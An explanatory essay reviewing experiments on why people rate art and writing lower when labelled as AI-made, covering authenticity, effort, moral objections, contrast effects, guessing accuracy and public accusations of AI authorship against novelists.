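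People attribute some mental abilities to software. *On the Social-Relational Moral Standing of AI* reports that participants credited an image generator with the ability to create art and even some ability to experience it, though not with the ability to experience things in general. In Raj and colleagues' creative writing experiments, however, the AI label had a large effect on beliefs about the author. In one experiment, it lowered ratings of how well the author understood human feelings by a full point, more than twice as much as it lowered ratings of the story's appeal.

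If these beliefs caused the penalty, raising people's opinion of AI's emotional abilities should reduce it. Raj and colleagues gave participants an article about those abilities, which they had already checked did raise people's opinion, but its readers penalised AI writing as much as anyone else. This is some of the best evidence against the explanation, because the researchers changed the belief instead of just measuring it. A reader could, though, accept that software is good at handling emotions and still doubt that it has any.

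*Humans versus AI* adds weaker evidence on whether viewers look for a mind behind a picture. If they do, people who score high on empathy might be expected to feel its absence most. The label affected their judgements no more than anyone else's, but with only 148 people, the study could easily have missed a modest difference.

Seeming alive improved how people judged the robots in Brussels, but giving an AI author a name and a picture had no reliable benefit. Perhaps people are moved by watching something behave like an artist, but not by reading about one they have to imagine.

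### Authenticity, and what mediation can prove

Raj and colleagues favour authenticity as the main explanation. *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) also reports it as the strongest factor in their experiments. Their evidence comes from mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect occurs through an intermediate factor. They test whether the label makes a story seem less authentic, and whether this makes it less appealing.

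One of their experiments had 856 readers, each of whom rated a story that ChatGPT had written. Among those who read a plain statement about the author, the story was 0.418 points less appealing if the statement credited an AI model instead of a person. The analysis splits this gap in three steps:

1. The AI label lowered the story's authenticity rating by 0.618 points.
2. Among readers who had seen the same label, each extra point of authenticity went with 0.650 more points of appeal.
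3. Multiplying the two gives 0.618 × 0.650 = 0.402, the part of the gap that runs through authenticity.

On these figures, authenticity accounts for 0.402 of the 0.418 penalty, or 96%, and so seems to explain almost all of it. The remaining 0.016 is indistinguishable from zero.

But the same readers also rated several other things, and each of them can go through the same three steps.

| What readers rated | Change under the AI label | Change in appeal per extra point | Part of the 0.418 gap |
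|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | −0.618 | +0.650 | 0.402 |
| Author's understanding of feelings | −0.998 | +0.442 | 0.441 |
| Author's emotional abilities | −1.116 | +0.437 | 0.488 |
| Author's cognitive abilities | −0.777 | +0.512 | 0.398 |
| Liking for the author | −0.622 | +0.689 | 0.429 |
| Humanness | −0.779 | +0.432 | 0.337 |
| Eeriness | +0.474 | −0.494 | 0.234 |

Five of the seven factors each account for nearly all of the penalty or more than all of it, and the separate shares of all seven add up to more than six times the penalty. They overlap heavily, because a reader who thinks an author understands feelings will probably also like the author and find the story authentic. Perceived effort also accounted for more than all of the penalty in earlier experiments by Raj and colleagues, where controlling for it left a small bonus for AI.

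Raj and colleagues have two reasons for singling out authenticity. It had a similar effect in every experiment that measured it (though in one it only reduced the penalty on creativity), and its link with appeal remained when they controlled for the other measures. These are good reasons to think authenticity is more than a stand-in for those measures, but they can't establish that it causes the penalty.

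Step 2, from authenticity to appeal, is harder to establish. The researchers assigned only the label at random, so they can conclude that it lowered authenticity ratings, but not that lower authenticity reduced appeal. A reader who enjoyed a story may call it authentic for that reason, and a generous reader will give high marks for both. Either would produce a strong link between authenticity and appeal even if authenticity had no influence on appeal.

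An earlier experiment in *Putting the Art in Artificial* suggests that people can like or dislike a picture before they judge whether a computer made it. Some participants rated pictures before anyone asked them which ones a computer had made. They gave lower ratings to the pictures they later guessed were computer-generated, and the difference was about as large as among participants who guessed first. Either their dislike influenced the guess, or something in the picture, such as rigid lines, produced both.

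"Authentic" is also close in meaning to "made by a person", at least for a poem about regret. A reader who is told that software wrote the poem and then rates its authenticity low may be doing little more than repeating the label. Raj and colleagues adapted their authenticity scale from consumer research, so it may not separate the two senses Dutton distinguished, whether a poem's stated origin is true and whether the poem is sincere.

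A better test would keep the AI label and vary the authenticity. Researchers could tell one group that an AI wrote the poem from a widow's own diary, and another that the AI invented the widow. Messer came fairly close with the artist who trained the AI on their own pictures. People were more willing to call the result art, but they didn't like it more.

### The belief that only humans create

In *Defending humankind*, Millet and colleagues explain the penalty as a defence of human uniqueness. Their four experiments support the idea that people judge a work labelled as AI-made to be less creative, so they feel less awe and therefore like it less. The effect was stronger among people who believe that only humans can be creative. The researchers conclude that marking down AI art appears to protect a worldview that AI has shaken.

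This may be right, but there is a simpler explanation. Someone who sincerely believes that only humans can be creative will naturally give an AI picture a low score for creativity, even if they don't feel threatened by it.

In two experiments with 1,817 readers in total, Raj and colleagues used a questionnaire to measure how much readers felt their own identity was threatened. The AI label hardly changed the scores, and the scores were almost unrelated to how appealing readers found a story. This counts against the idea that people judge AI art harshly to defend themselves against a threat. The evidence isn't decisive, because people may feel secure in their own identity and still dislike the thought that humanity is losing its monopoly on art.

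The effect of a label depends partly on the viewer's attitude to AI. In the second study of *Humans versus AI*, a human label raised a picture's perceived worth by about 0.5 points on the five-point scale for a person with average attitudes, but by only about 0.3 for someone ten points more positive about AI on the study's questionnaire. Believing that creativity can be learned made no difference to this gain, although the researchers had expected people with that belief to rate AI art more favourably.

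### Moral objections to training

Some people rate AI art lower because they think its makers wronged other artists. In Scientific American's *People who know more about AI art find it less ethical*, the researcher Ionela Bara describes three experiments with 100 people each. In one, participants saw 40 landscapes and portraits that DALL-E 3 had generated in the style of the Spanish painter Joaquín Sorolla. Half also read a short, neutral text explaining that such software learns from a large dataset of art images and descriptions that can include the artist's name.

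People who had read the text found the pictures less morally acceptable, especially if someone gained money or acclaim from them, but they did not find them less attractive. In another experiment, people who knew how the software worked did not think better of a picture after learning that it had been sold, exhibited or praised.

Bara takes this to mean that learning about AI makes people reflect on ethics, not aesthetics. The moral result is plausible, but with about 50 people in each group, the experiment would usually miss an effect on attractiveness smaller than about half a standard deviation. The AI label's effect on liking is often about half that size. Moral objections could therefore cause much of the drop in liking, even if this experiment did not detect their effect on attractiveness.

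In the remaining experiment, people rapidly matched pictures labelled "AI art" or "human art" with words such as "good" or "bad", and showed no strong automatic preference for either. This is consistent with the small penalty that Wang and colleagues found among hurried viewers. Bara concludes that people learn their moral resistance over time. The evidence doesn't establish this, because none of the experiments followed anyone over time.

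Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some people reject AI art because of lost jobs or unlicensed training data. A caption explaining that the snow in a picture suggests longing won't answer these objections, because the objections don't come from misunderstanding the picture.

### Broken expectations

*Beyond ethics and aesthetics* (Dolese, 2026) combines several of these causes into one theory. Dolese argues that most people informally think of art as the product of an artist who has an insight, works at it, and leaves traces of both in the finished piece. Viewers value a work partly by reconstructing that history, which they can't do with an AI picture. The theory predicts "aesthetic anger" that a rule about who creates has been broken, and "ontological unease" at software that imitates something people thought only humans could do.

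Dolese offers hypotheses and no new data, but some existing results are relevant to them. Raj and colleagues measured eeriness, which is the closest of their ratings to ontological unease. The AI label made stories seem eerier, and eeriness accounted for a little over half of the gap in appeal, less than any other rating did.

Under the theory, a viewer can also admire a picture and resent it at once, so an AI label might produce mixed feelings. Raj and colleagues tested this in two experiments by asking readers to rate a story's good and bad qualities separately. They scored mixed feelings as the average of the two ratings minus the difference between them, so a reader who gave 3 for both scored 3, and one who gave 4 and 1 scored −0.5. The AI label lowered readers' opinion of the story but did not make their feelings more mixed. The average score was 1.04 without the label and 0.97 with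 it in one experiment, and about 1.1 either way in the other.

Dolese expects people to accept AI more readily when they see it as a tool or collaborator, because they can still see a human history behind the work. Raj and colleagues found no such effect, at least for writing.

*Creativity and aesthetic evaluation of AI-generated artworks* raises the narrower possibility that people expect AI art to have a particular style. Chamberlain and colleagues found signs of this expectation years before Midjourney, when participants attributed 73% of recognisable pictures to humans but only 52% of abstract ones. If a clash with the expected style caused the penalty, the AI label should lower ratings more for recognisable pictures than for abstract ones. Wang and colleagues found a penalty of 0.46 points for recognisable pictures and 0.38 for abstract ones, but this difference is small enough to be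 chance.

### Which penalties could fade

If the penalty comes mainly from perceived effort, it should shrink for artists who can show how much work they did. Paul Freeman, for example, could film the weeks he spends on a picture. The estimates in *Humans versus AI* suggest that this would raise his prices more than people's liking for the picture, because a point of perceived effort added twice as much to an "AI" picture's worth as to how much people liked it. The cafe owner who typed one line has no such work to show. As the software gets faster, buyers may assume that everyone who uses it puts in as little effort as the cafe owner.

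If people rate AI-labelled art lower because it seems to lack meaning, that penalty would be the easiest to reduce, since a caption might be enough. But participants in Wang and colleagues' experiment had to spend at least five seconds on each picture. Customers who glance at a poster while waiting for coffee may not read the caption, though they probably won't think about the poster enough to judge it more harshly either.

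If the penalty rests on the belief that creativity is uniquely human, it could fade as generations who grew up with AI replace older ones. But the evidence that younger people mind less is mixed, and Raj and colleagues found no consistent difference by demographics or familiarity with AI tools. Younger people may also adopt the belief later, particularly if AI threatens their jobs.

If Bara is right, moral objections will spread as more people learn how companies train the software, and should weaken if companies license the pictures they use. An illustrator alone can't do much about that, except choose a generator trained on licensed pictures and say so.

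A penalty based on authenticity is the most likely to last, because better software wouldn't remove it. Even the prize-winning stories lost appeal when they were labelled as AI-written, so a flawless AI story should lose appeal too. More labour wouldn't remove the penalty either, if people miss having someone who meant what the work expresses. But Raj told Dolan that everything about AI is "a moving target right now", and attitudes could change. People might come to accept a good story without caring whether anyone meant it, as they already do with a good deal of advertising, though few of them would call that advertising art.

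## Whether AI art lowers the standing of human-made art

Even if people continue to value AI art less than human art, they could come to think less of both. A few teams have tested this by keeping the human work the same and changing what people see before or beside it. People have mostly valued the human work more when they saw it with AI work, provided they knew which was which.

### The same painting after an AI painting

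Psychologists call it a contrast effect when seeing one work changes how people judge another. In their third experiment, Horton and colleagues tested for this by showing 405 people two paintings of similar style that had earlier received similar ratings. They said both were for sale at a private gallery. Everyone saw the same paintings in the same order, and only the labels varied. When the second painting was labelled as human-made, people rated its aesthetic qualities more highly if the first was labelled as an AI program's work rather than another person's.

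The fourth experiment repeated the test with 789 new people, and the researchers published their plan in advance. This time people rated how creative, novel, likeable and suitable for a gallery each painting was, and the researchers averaged the answers into a creativity score out of 7. The second painting scored 4.62 when both paintings were labelled as human-made, 4.85 when only the first was labelled as AI-made, and 4.24 when only the second was.

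Seeing an AI painting first raised the human painting's score by 0.23 points, less than the 0.38 points that an AI label took away. The published standard errors imply a standard deviation of about 1.3, so the gain is a Cohen's d of roughly 0.18. In a fifth experiment, the effect was almost the same (d of about 0.17) in a representative sample of 709 Americans who saw pairs drawn at random from 28 images. The effect therefore doesn't depend on one particular pair of paintings, but it is small. With a d of 0.17, a random person who has just seen an AI painting scores the human one higher than a random person who hasn't about 55% of the time.

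It is unclear why the human painting gained. Comparison with a machine doesn't seem to have reminded people how much labour painting takes, since their guesses of how long the human painting took to make barely changed. The average guess was 30.9 hours after an AI painting and 30.5 after a human one in the fifth experiment, and in the fourth it was slightly lower after an AI painting. Dislike of AI doesn't seem to explain the gain either, since it remained when the researchers controlled for people's attitudes to the technology.

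The gain did not clearly extend to money either. In the fifth experiment, the average estimate of the human painting's value rose from $133 to $168 after people saw an AI painting, but the rise could be due to chance. The estimates also became much more scattered, probably because a few people named very high prices. In the fourth experiment, the average rose by less than $5.

Horton and colleagues go too far in concluding that their results refute the claim that "art is dead", because people scored one painting only a minute or so after seeing another. Someone can find a human painting more creative than a machine's and still think painting matters less than it used to. They also advise art markets to keep human and AI work apart, because they expect cheap AI pictures to pull down average prices. Doing so would remove the comparison that made the human painting look better. The Vault market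 in Belfast has already given up that comparison by banning AI work.

### Human work up, or AI work down

In *Drawing the full picture on diverging findings*, Neef and colleagues tested whether the gap in ratings between pictures labelled as human-made and AI-made comes from higher ratings for human work or lower ratings for AI work. In May 2023 they asked 952 German internet users to rate 20 pieces of digital art for attractiveness and say whether they would buy them. Some people saw all 20 with an AI label and others saw them all with a human label. The rest saw ten with each label in a random order, with the labels swapped for half of them so that every picture appeared under both.

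| Rating and label | Average when all labels were the same | Average when labels were mixed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would buy, "human" | 3.17 | 3.38 | +0.21 |
| Would buy, "AI" | 3.07 | 3.12 | +0.05 |
| Attractive, "human" | 3.98 | 4.28 | +0.30 |
| Attractive, "AI" | 3.91 | 4.05 | +0.14 |

People who saw only one kind of label gave nearly the same ratings whether it said "human" or "AI". When people saw both labels, they rated "human" pictures reliably higher than when that label appeared alone, while the small rises for "AI" pictures could be chance. Neef and colleagues conclude that people favour human work when it competes with AI work, but are not biased against AI. Horton and colleagues found that ratings moved in both directions, since their AI label also lowered a painting's rating well below its score as a human work. Neither team found that AI work lowered the ratings of human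 work.

People who scored higher on a questionnaire about taking other people's points of view were more willing than others to buy "human" pictures and less willing to buy "AI" ones. The trait did not have the same effect on how attractive they found the two kinds. Part of the extra willingness to buy may therefore be solidarity with artists rather than admiration for the drawing.

Midjourney generated every picture in this experiment. The pictures labeled as human-made gained because people believed the label, so shoppers' goodwill would benefit an illustrator who lied about drawing a picture as much as one who had drawn it.

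Neef and colleagues think the bias appears mainly when the two kinds of art compete. *Comparative Designs Reveal Preferences for Human-Generated Rather Than AI-Generated Art* (Jacobs, Pazhoohi and colleagues, 2025) offers some support. In one experiment, 250 people rated art on a scale, and in another, 102 people had to choose between two works. People preferred human art when they had to choose, but the ratings did not reliably show this preference. The researchers argue that choosing between works is closer to how people meet art in real life. That describes shopping for prints online better than seeing a poster in a cafe.

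But people can rate AI work lower without comparing it with human work, as readers of AI-labelled stories did when each saw only one text. Malecki and colleagues found another example in their experiment, which also covered artists' careers.

### Opinions of art as a career

Ratings of a painting are only indirect evidence of how people regard painters. In *The impact of exposure to generative AI art on aesthetic appreciation*, Malecki, Messingschlager and Appel (2025) also asked about careers in the arts. They randomly divided 470 Americans into three groups. One group saw a picture credited to Mika J. Baker, a fictional artist described as born in 1956 and educated at Dartmouth College. Another saw the same picture credited to generative AI, and the third saw no picture. The picture was one of three made with Midjourney, which showed a woman in a street, a river landscape and a castle in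 the clouds.

Appreciation of the picture averaged 4.32 out of 7 when it was credited to AI and 4.93 when it was credited to Baker (d = 0.47). That is a large gap for people who each saw one picture and one label. Baker's short biography may have widened it, and a single label may affect people more than the same label repeated under 20 pictures. Because nobody saw a picture without a credit, the experiment can't show whether the AI credit lowered appreciation or Baker's raised it.

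Everyone then rated statements such as "A person who wants to become an artist should go for it." The average rating was 5.47 out of 7 among people who had seen no picture, 5.63 among those who had seen the "AI" picture and 5.89 among those who had seen Baker's. The researchers had predicted that the "AI" group would score lower than both other groups, but its score did not differ significantly from either.

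A non-significant result is weak evidence of no effect when the experiment is too small to detect the effect reliably. Malecki and colleagues calculated that they had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.29, though the figure is nearer 0.32 for the two-sided tests they reported. The gap between the "AI" and "human" groups was d = 0.22. If that is its true size, an experiment with about 157 people in each group would miss it roughly half the time.

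The comparison with people who saw no picture is more informative about the fear, because it shows whether seeing AI art lowers opinions from where they already stood. Here the "AI" group scored 0.16 points *higher*, with a standard error of about 0.14, so the 95% range is

0.16 ± 1.96 × 0.14 = −0.11 to 0.43.

The data therefore fit poorly with a fall of much more than a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale. One picture openly credited to AI seems to do little or no immediate harm to people's opinion of art as a career.

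The people most impressed by the "AI" picture didn't think worse of art careers either. The correlation between liking it and attitudes to art careers was 0.04, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. However, people who credited AI in general with more self-control and ability to plan had slightly lower opinions of art careers, with a correlation of about −0.2 in both picture groups. Seeing one AI picture didn't raise people's estimate of AI's abilities. Years of increasingly capable software might raise it, which could lower opinions of art careers, but the correlation is so weak that it is only a reason to study the possibility.

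People who saw the picture credited to Baker were more positive about art careers than people who saw no picture (d = 0.35). This comparison was unplanned, so it needs repeating. If the result holds, artists could lose some standing as AI art replaces human-made art, even if seeing AI art doesn't lower anyone's opinion of them. A cafe that replaces drawn prints with generated ones, for example, removes something that reminded customers of artists.

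The questions also measure standing imperfectly. An uncle may admire artists enormously and still tell his niece to become a dentist.

### When people don't know which is which

All these gains for human work came from people who had been told who made each picture and generally had no reason to doubt it. In their second experiment, Horton and colleagues told one group only that some of the 28 images were human-made and others AI-made. This group rated the images as less skilful than did people who saw them without any mention of AI. The published test statistic for the comparison with unlabelled images is −5.16 for this group and −5.59 for people told that AI had made every image, so being told that some images were AI-made lowered perceived skill nearly as much as being told that all of them were.

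The researchers suggest that these people correctly assumed the pictures were a mixture and marked down the ones they took for AI. Marking down half the pictures should have lowered the average by about half as much as labelling all of them as AI. The actual drop was larger, so people probably suspected more than half. They also can't have suspected only the generated pictures. In an earlier pilot test, people guessing on a scale from 1 (definitely human) to 6 (definitely AI) gave the real paintings an average of 2.60 and the generated ones 2.65. Painters such as Gauguin must therefore have lost some of the credit for their skill.

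Uncertainty didn't make people less willing to call the pictures art. Its effects on price and on how inspiring the pictures seemed are unclear, because the published test statistics for those two results don't match the published significance levels. The people who saw no labels may also have differed only in that they weren't thinking about AI. Still, the result suggests that doubt can harm human work in circumstances where a clear label would help it.

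Contrast with AI art could also make human work look worse when labels are missing. Horton and colleagues chose paintings that people otherwise rated alike, so in their experiments only the label made the AI painting the weaker of the pair. *Human perception of art in the age of artificial intelligence* reports that people who saw no labels consistently preferred AI-generated works to paintings by real people in a similar style.

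A simple model shows how much this could matter. Suppose a shopper judges each seabird print by how far it exceeds the average of those seen recently, and a careful drawing of a gannet deserves 6 out of 7. If other seabirds average 4, the drawing stands out by 2 points. If the shopper's feed then fills with unlabelled AI-generated gannets that also look like a 6, the average climbs towards 6 and the drawing stops standing out. If the same images are labelled, the shopper may mark them down to 4 because nobody drew them, and the drawing keeps its lead.

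### What longer exposure might do

Some evidence exists on how repetition affects the appreciation of art, but none of it directly tests whether AI art lowers the standing of human-made art. Smith (2025), in *The Roles of Implicit and Explicit Memory on Aesthetic Experiences*, showed people abstract paintings and later asked them to rate those paintings alongside new ones. When people had seen a painting three times, they found it less moving than a new one (2.96 out of 5 against 3.19). A separate group, asked how much they liked the paintings, gave both kinds almost identical scores (2.97 and 2.98). A survey that asks only what people like could therefore miss a fall in how deeply art affects them.

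But Smith showed people the same paintings repeatedly, while a feed keeps showing new ones, and people may tire of a style more slowly than of a picture. Smith also tested whether seeing AI art repeatedly makes people more likely to think a human made it. A first experiment suggested that it does, but the effect disappeared in a larger sample.

By 2025, the Chinese painters interviewed for *Tracing Generative AI in Digital Art* had been surrounded by AI images for years. One found them numbing and said, "AI works are everywhere, and they all feel a bit too perfect." Another felt indifferent when scrolling through feeds full of AI art and said, "Nothing moves me anymore." Both were talking about AI images. If their boredom is limited to those images, a drawn picture could come as a relief, which fits the contrast effect. If it spreads to pictures in general, people will appreciate human work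 less too. The interviews can't show which is happening, and professional painters may notice the difference between AI and human work sooner than other people.

Makers may also lose some regard for their own work. Brookings' *When people think AI did the creative work* describes an experiment in which people who thought AI had done the creative part found their own task less meaningful and put in less effort. This harms the person doing the work, though an audience might never notice. *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* (Kim, Jin and Lee, 2026) found that illustrators on the Japanese art site Pixiv cut their uploads most when their subjects had the largest influx of AI pictures, but competition could explain this even if audiences admired them as much as ever.

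Audiences' tastes may change too. *Why Slop Matters* (2026), a paper on cheap, mass-produced AI content, lists as an open question how the spread of such content will change the kind of content people want. No experiment in this field has shown that seeing a lot of AI art makes people think less of work they know a person made. But the experiments lasted only minutes, so they could hardly have detected such an effect.

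### An experiment that would test the fear

Research on chatbots shows why experiments lasting only minutes aren't enough. In one set of experiments, *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) found that people who had shared their feelings with an AI became more likely to choose an AI over a person next time. But a choice made straight after a conversation might only reflect what was freshest in people's minds, so the researchers ran a month-long study with OpenAI, in which they randomly assigned people to different kinds of daily conversation.

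First impressions can also mislead. In the month-long study *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), people at first rated an AI that sought a relationship 11 percentage points more engaging than one that avoided it, but its appeal declined as they kept using it. The boost human art gets from comparison with AI art might fade similarly once AI pictures are no longer new, or it might grow as people learn to value what is scarce.

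In a similar study of art, researchers could give volunteers an app that shows them 30 illustrations a day for six months. One randomly chosen group would see only human work, another would see half human and half AI work with accurate labels, and a third would see the same mixture without labels. The researchers would check beforehand that the human and AI pictures were equally attractive, since otherwise a difference between the groups might come from picture quality.

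Two weeks after the app stopped, all participants would watch a film of an illustrator drawing a gannet, then rate the drawing, the skill it took and the worth of being able to draw. The delay would reduce the influence of the last picture they saw. Because the film would show who made the drawing, doubt about its maker couldn't be the reason if people who had seen the unlabelled mixture rated it lower than people who had seen only human work. Their standards, or their respect for drawing, would have changed. If only their ratings of unfilmed drawings were lower, the cause would be suspicion, which illustrators could address by filming themselves at work.

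The study would need to be large, because Horton and colleagues' gains were small and any loss might be too. The number of people per group needed for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size d is about 2 × (2.8 / d)². For a d of 0.15 that comes to

2 × (2.8 / 0.15)² ≈ 700,

or about 2,100 people in three groups, before allowing for those who stop opening the app. That is fewer than the 2,965 who took part in Horton and colleagues' six experiments, though keeping people for six months costs far more than paying them a dollar for a short survey.

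Even this experiment would probably underestimate the effect of AI art on public opinion. Volunteers in the human-only group would still see AI-generated posters in cafes and AI pictures in many apps, so the experiment could measure only the effect of seeing more AI art. It would now be hard to find a comparison group that had seen none.

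## Guessing, suspicion and proof when the maker is unknown

Most pictures in a cafe or a feed carry no reliable label, so anyone who wants to know whether a person made them has to guess. People guess only slightly better than chance, and they tend to credit humans with the pictures they like best. A wrong guess does little harm if people keep it to themselves, but if they make it in public, an artist may have to prove that they made the picture themselves, which is very hard.

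### How well people guess

In the autumn of 2024 Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, posted 50 pictures and asked readers which ones a human had made. People had made 24, from fifteenth-century panel paintings to recent digital illustrations. The other 26 came from image generators, and Alexander had left out any with obvious faults such as mangled hands. More than 11,000 people took this "AI Art Turing Test". The median score was 60%, compared with about 50% for random guessing.

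Zihan Chen, Di Zhu and Lei Nico Zheng analysed all 542,208 answers in *Beauty Is Human*. Readers took 42% of the AI pictures for human work. They also took 37% of the human pictures for AI work, which is the mistake that matters to an illustrator. A typical reader would therefore have given the verdict "AI" to

24 × 0.37 ≈ 9 human pictures and 26 × 0.58 ≈ 15 AI pictures,

so more than a third of those verdicts were false.

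The share of suspicions that are wrong also depends on how common AI pictures are. If 10 of the 100 prints at a craft market were AI-generated, and shoppers guessed exactly as well as Alexander's readers, they would rightly suspect about 6 of the 10 and wrongly suspect about 33 of the other 90. About 85% of their suspicions would be wrong. Real shoppers would probably suspect fewer prints, because they expect to find human work there. Still, suspicion is most likely to be wrong in the places that have done most to keep AI work out.

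The score of Alexander's readers was not unusual, although they chose to take the test, were probably more interested in AI than most people, and were shown pictures he had picked to be difficult. *But Can You Draw It Live?* (Shen, Carrera and colleagues, 2026) cites an online experiment in which 12,500 people were right about 62% of the time. Expertise helped Alexander's readers only a little. Those who called art their job or greatest passion got 67% right. Image generators have improved since 2024, so the same people might do worse today.

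### Favourites look human

After judging whether pictures were made by humans, readers named their favourite. Of the 9,152 who had judged their favourite, 76.6% thought a human had made it, compared with 54.6% of other readers who judged the same pictures. The gap stayed at about 22 percentage points when Chen and colleagues adjusted for how often each reader said "human" and how human each picture looked to readers overall.

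The results don't fit the explanation that people love good paintings and recognise them as human. The gap was almost the same for AI favourites as for human ones, and it was no smaller among readers who had seen none of the pictures before. AI pictures made up 56% of the favourites. The most popular, an AI picture called *Riverside Cafe*, was the favourite of 642 readers, and 69% of all readers thought a human had made it.

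Readers who relied mainly on technical errors, such as hands with too many fingers, showed as large a gap as those who admitted to judging good or creative art as human.

The readers who disliked AI art most were slightly better than the rest at spotting it, getting 64% of their answers right, but many of them were also fooled by it.

| Reader's opinion of AI art | Chose an AI picture as favourite | Of those, took it for human work | Share of the whole group who did both |
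|---|---|---|---|
| Most negative | 47% | 80% | 37% |
| Neutral | 55% | 69% | 38% |
| Most positive | 60% | 56% | 34% |

More than a third of the people with the lowest opinion of AI art therefore chose an AI picture as their favourite and believed that a person had made it. They tended to choose AI pictures that also looked human-made to other readers, and they were about 9 percentage points more likely than admirers of AI art to think a person had made the same picture.

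Alexander asked readers their opinion of AI art only after they had judged the pictures, so the judgements may have shaped the opinions. Someone who credits every good picture to a human will conclude that AI makes only the bad ones. People could hold that belief for years without seeing evidence against it, as long as nobody tells them who made the pictures they admire.

The same pattern appears in poetry. Brian Porter and Edouard Machery had 230 people read ten unattributed poems. Poets such as Shakespeare and Emily Dickinson wrote five of them, and ChatGPT 3.5, already an old model, wrote the other five in the styles of other poets. People rated each poem and then said whether a human had written it. They were right 47% of the time, slightly worse than chance, because they thought a human had written 61% of ChatGPT's poems but only 55% of the poets'.

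The readers also rated ChatGPT's poems higher, at 5.30 out of 7 against 4.18. Chen and colleagues reanalysed the answers and found that each extra point for quality went with an 11.5-point higher chance that the reader credited the poem to a human. Taking quality as a sign of a human author therefore tended to lead readers to the wrong answer.

### Does belief cause liking, or liking cause belief?

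Suppose a shopper loves an unlabelled print of a gannet and thinks a person drew it. Perhaps the shopper enjoyed the print more because of that belief, which would be the human premium operating even without a label. Or perhaps the shopper enjoyed the print first and concluded that only a person could have made something so moving. Chen and colleagues call this the "beauty-is-human" inference.

There is some evidence that believing a human made a work causes people to like it more. Porter and Machery told other participants who had supposedly written the poems, and those given a poet's name rated them 0.81 points higher than those told "an AI program". People told nothing rated the poems they credited to humans 0.89 points higher than the ones they credited to AI. The two gaps are about equal, as they would be if people's own guesses affected their ratings the way a label does. In Alexander's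 test, the gap between favourites and other pictures was also widest, at 25 points, among readers who disliked AI art, who presumably care most about a human maker.

But the gap was still 17 points among those who rated AI art most highly, which suggests that dislike of AI is not the only cause. Some readers gave a picture's beauty as their reason for judging it human, writing for example that it had "a gorgeous composition". When readers mentioned beauty, soul or creativity in an explanation, they judged the picture human 80% of the time. But these made up under 2% of all explanations, and they show only the reasons people noticed and wrote down.

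The order of the questions doesn't rule out that readers' guesses about the maker influenced their preferences. Alexander's readers named a favourite after judging every picture, so they could have chosen from those they had decided were human. Porter and Machery's readers rated each poem first, but they had been told in a consent form that the study was about authorship. They could have formed a view about the author while reading and rated the poem accordingly.

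Two other explanations are possible for the link between liking a picture and believing a person made it. A viewer may sense an intention behind a particular picture, and that impression may raise both the liking and the belief. Or people may want their answers to match. Controlling for each viewer's habits and each picture's general appearance cannot rule these out, because the impression is specific to one viewer looking at one picture.

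Chen and colleagues propose an experiment that could help show whether people take their pleasure in a picture as evidence that a human made it, or like it more because they believe a human made it. In earlier research, people in a good mood reported being more satisfied with life, unless someone had pointed out the cause of their mood. Researchers could similarly play pleasant music while people look at pictures, and remind half the viewers that the music may be affecting how they feel. The reminder should weaken the link between liking a picture and thinking a human made it if people treat pleasure as evidence, but change little if belief causes the liking.

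If believing that a picture is AI-made makes viewers like it less, suspicion directly spoils their enjoyment of human artists' work. If disliking a picture makes viewers more likely to believe it is AI-made, then the human pictures most at risk of an accusation are the ones viewers like least, and calling a picture AI-made is partly a way of saying it isn't very good.

### "AI-generated" as a complaint

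Amazon reviews suggest that some people do use the phrase that way. Dibia (2026), in *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, studied 863 one- to three-star reviews of 78 bestselling non-fiction books. An AI model scored how strongly each reviewer suspected that AI had written the book, and Dibia checked a sample of 50 by hand.

Only 38 of the reviews (4.4%) counted as suspicious, and two of those didn't mention AI authorship. Thirteen of the 38 were about three books on generative AI. In the other seven categories, which ranged from American history to gardening, the share was never above 6%. Dibia collected mostly unhappy reviews, and people who love a book rarely have a reason to ask whether a machine wrote it, so the share among all readers is probably lower.

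Some reviewers had good evidence. One wrote that a herbal guide had photographs of the wrong plants and that "the author doesn't exist". Others pointed to AI images in a colouring book. But 7 of the 36 genuine accusations gave no reason, and another 15 mainly cited the style or shallowness of the prose. Suspicious reviewers complained much more about shallow content than other unhappy reviewers did (d = 0.90).

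Two accusations were certainly false, at least as claims about authorship. One reviewer said in 2024 that most of a 2018 book was "AI generated", and another said in 2025 that a 2019 book read as if someone had copied it from ChatGPT. Both books came out before OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Critics used to call this kind of prose "padded" or "formulaic", which did not accuse the author of fraud.

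Dibia found no sign that suspicion hurt a book's position on the bestseller lists. Books with at least one accusation had a median rank of 5.5, against 7.0 for the others. This offers authors little reassurance, because the sample included only bestsellers and would have missed any book that suspicion had kept off the lists.

### Accusations in public

Publishers react faster than bestseller lists. Mia Ballard self-published her horror novel *Shy Girl* in February 2025. It collected thousands of ratings on Goodreads, and the publisher Hachette planned an American edition for May 2026. Readers began to say that AI had written it. In March 2026, The New York Times showed Hachette evidence for this, and the company dropped the book a day later (The Washington Times, 2026).

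The A.V. Club's *Hachette yanks horror novel Shy Girl from shelves* reports that the publisher concluded from its own investigation that large parts of the book were AI-generated, and that it also stopped selling the novel in Britain. 凤凰网's *AI写作指控席卷出版业* (2026), a Chinese summary of a WIRED article, reports that the detection company Pangram put the AI share of the text at about 78%. Ballard denies using AI to write the book. In For Reading Addicts' *Publisher pulls horror novel amid AI claims* (2026), she says that an acquaintance she hired to edit the original version had used it.

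Ballard concedes that AI was used on the text, so the evidence of AI use is stronger here than in most disputes. A detector can't show who used it, because it examines only the words. If Pangram's figure and Ballard's account are both right, a person invented the story and software supplied most of the wording. Readers would still have been misled about who wrote the prose, but not about whose idea the story was.

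The case of Thélyson Orélien, a Haitian-Canadian novelist, is less clear. *Canadian and French publishers stand by author accused of using AI* (Stargardter and Cheng, 2026) reports that a little-known X account ran passages of his prize-winning novel through Pangram and announced that AI had written nearly all of it. Orélien denied it and his publishers defended him. *Author of bestselling novel denies allegations he used AI for writing* (The News International, 2026) reports that he repeated the denial but admitted to past plagiarism. The admission made him harder to believe but didn't show that he had used AI.

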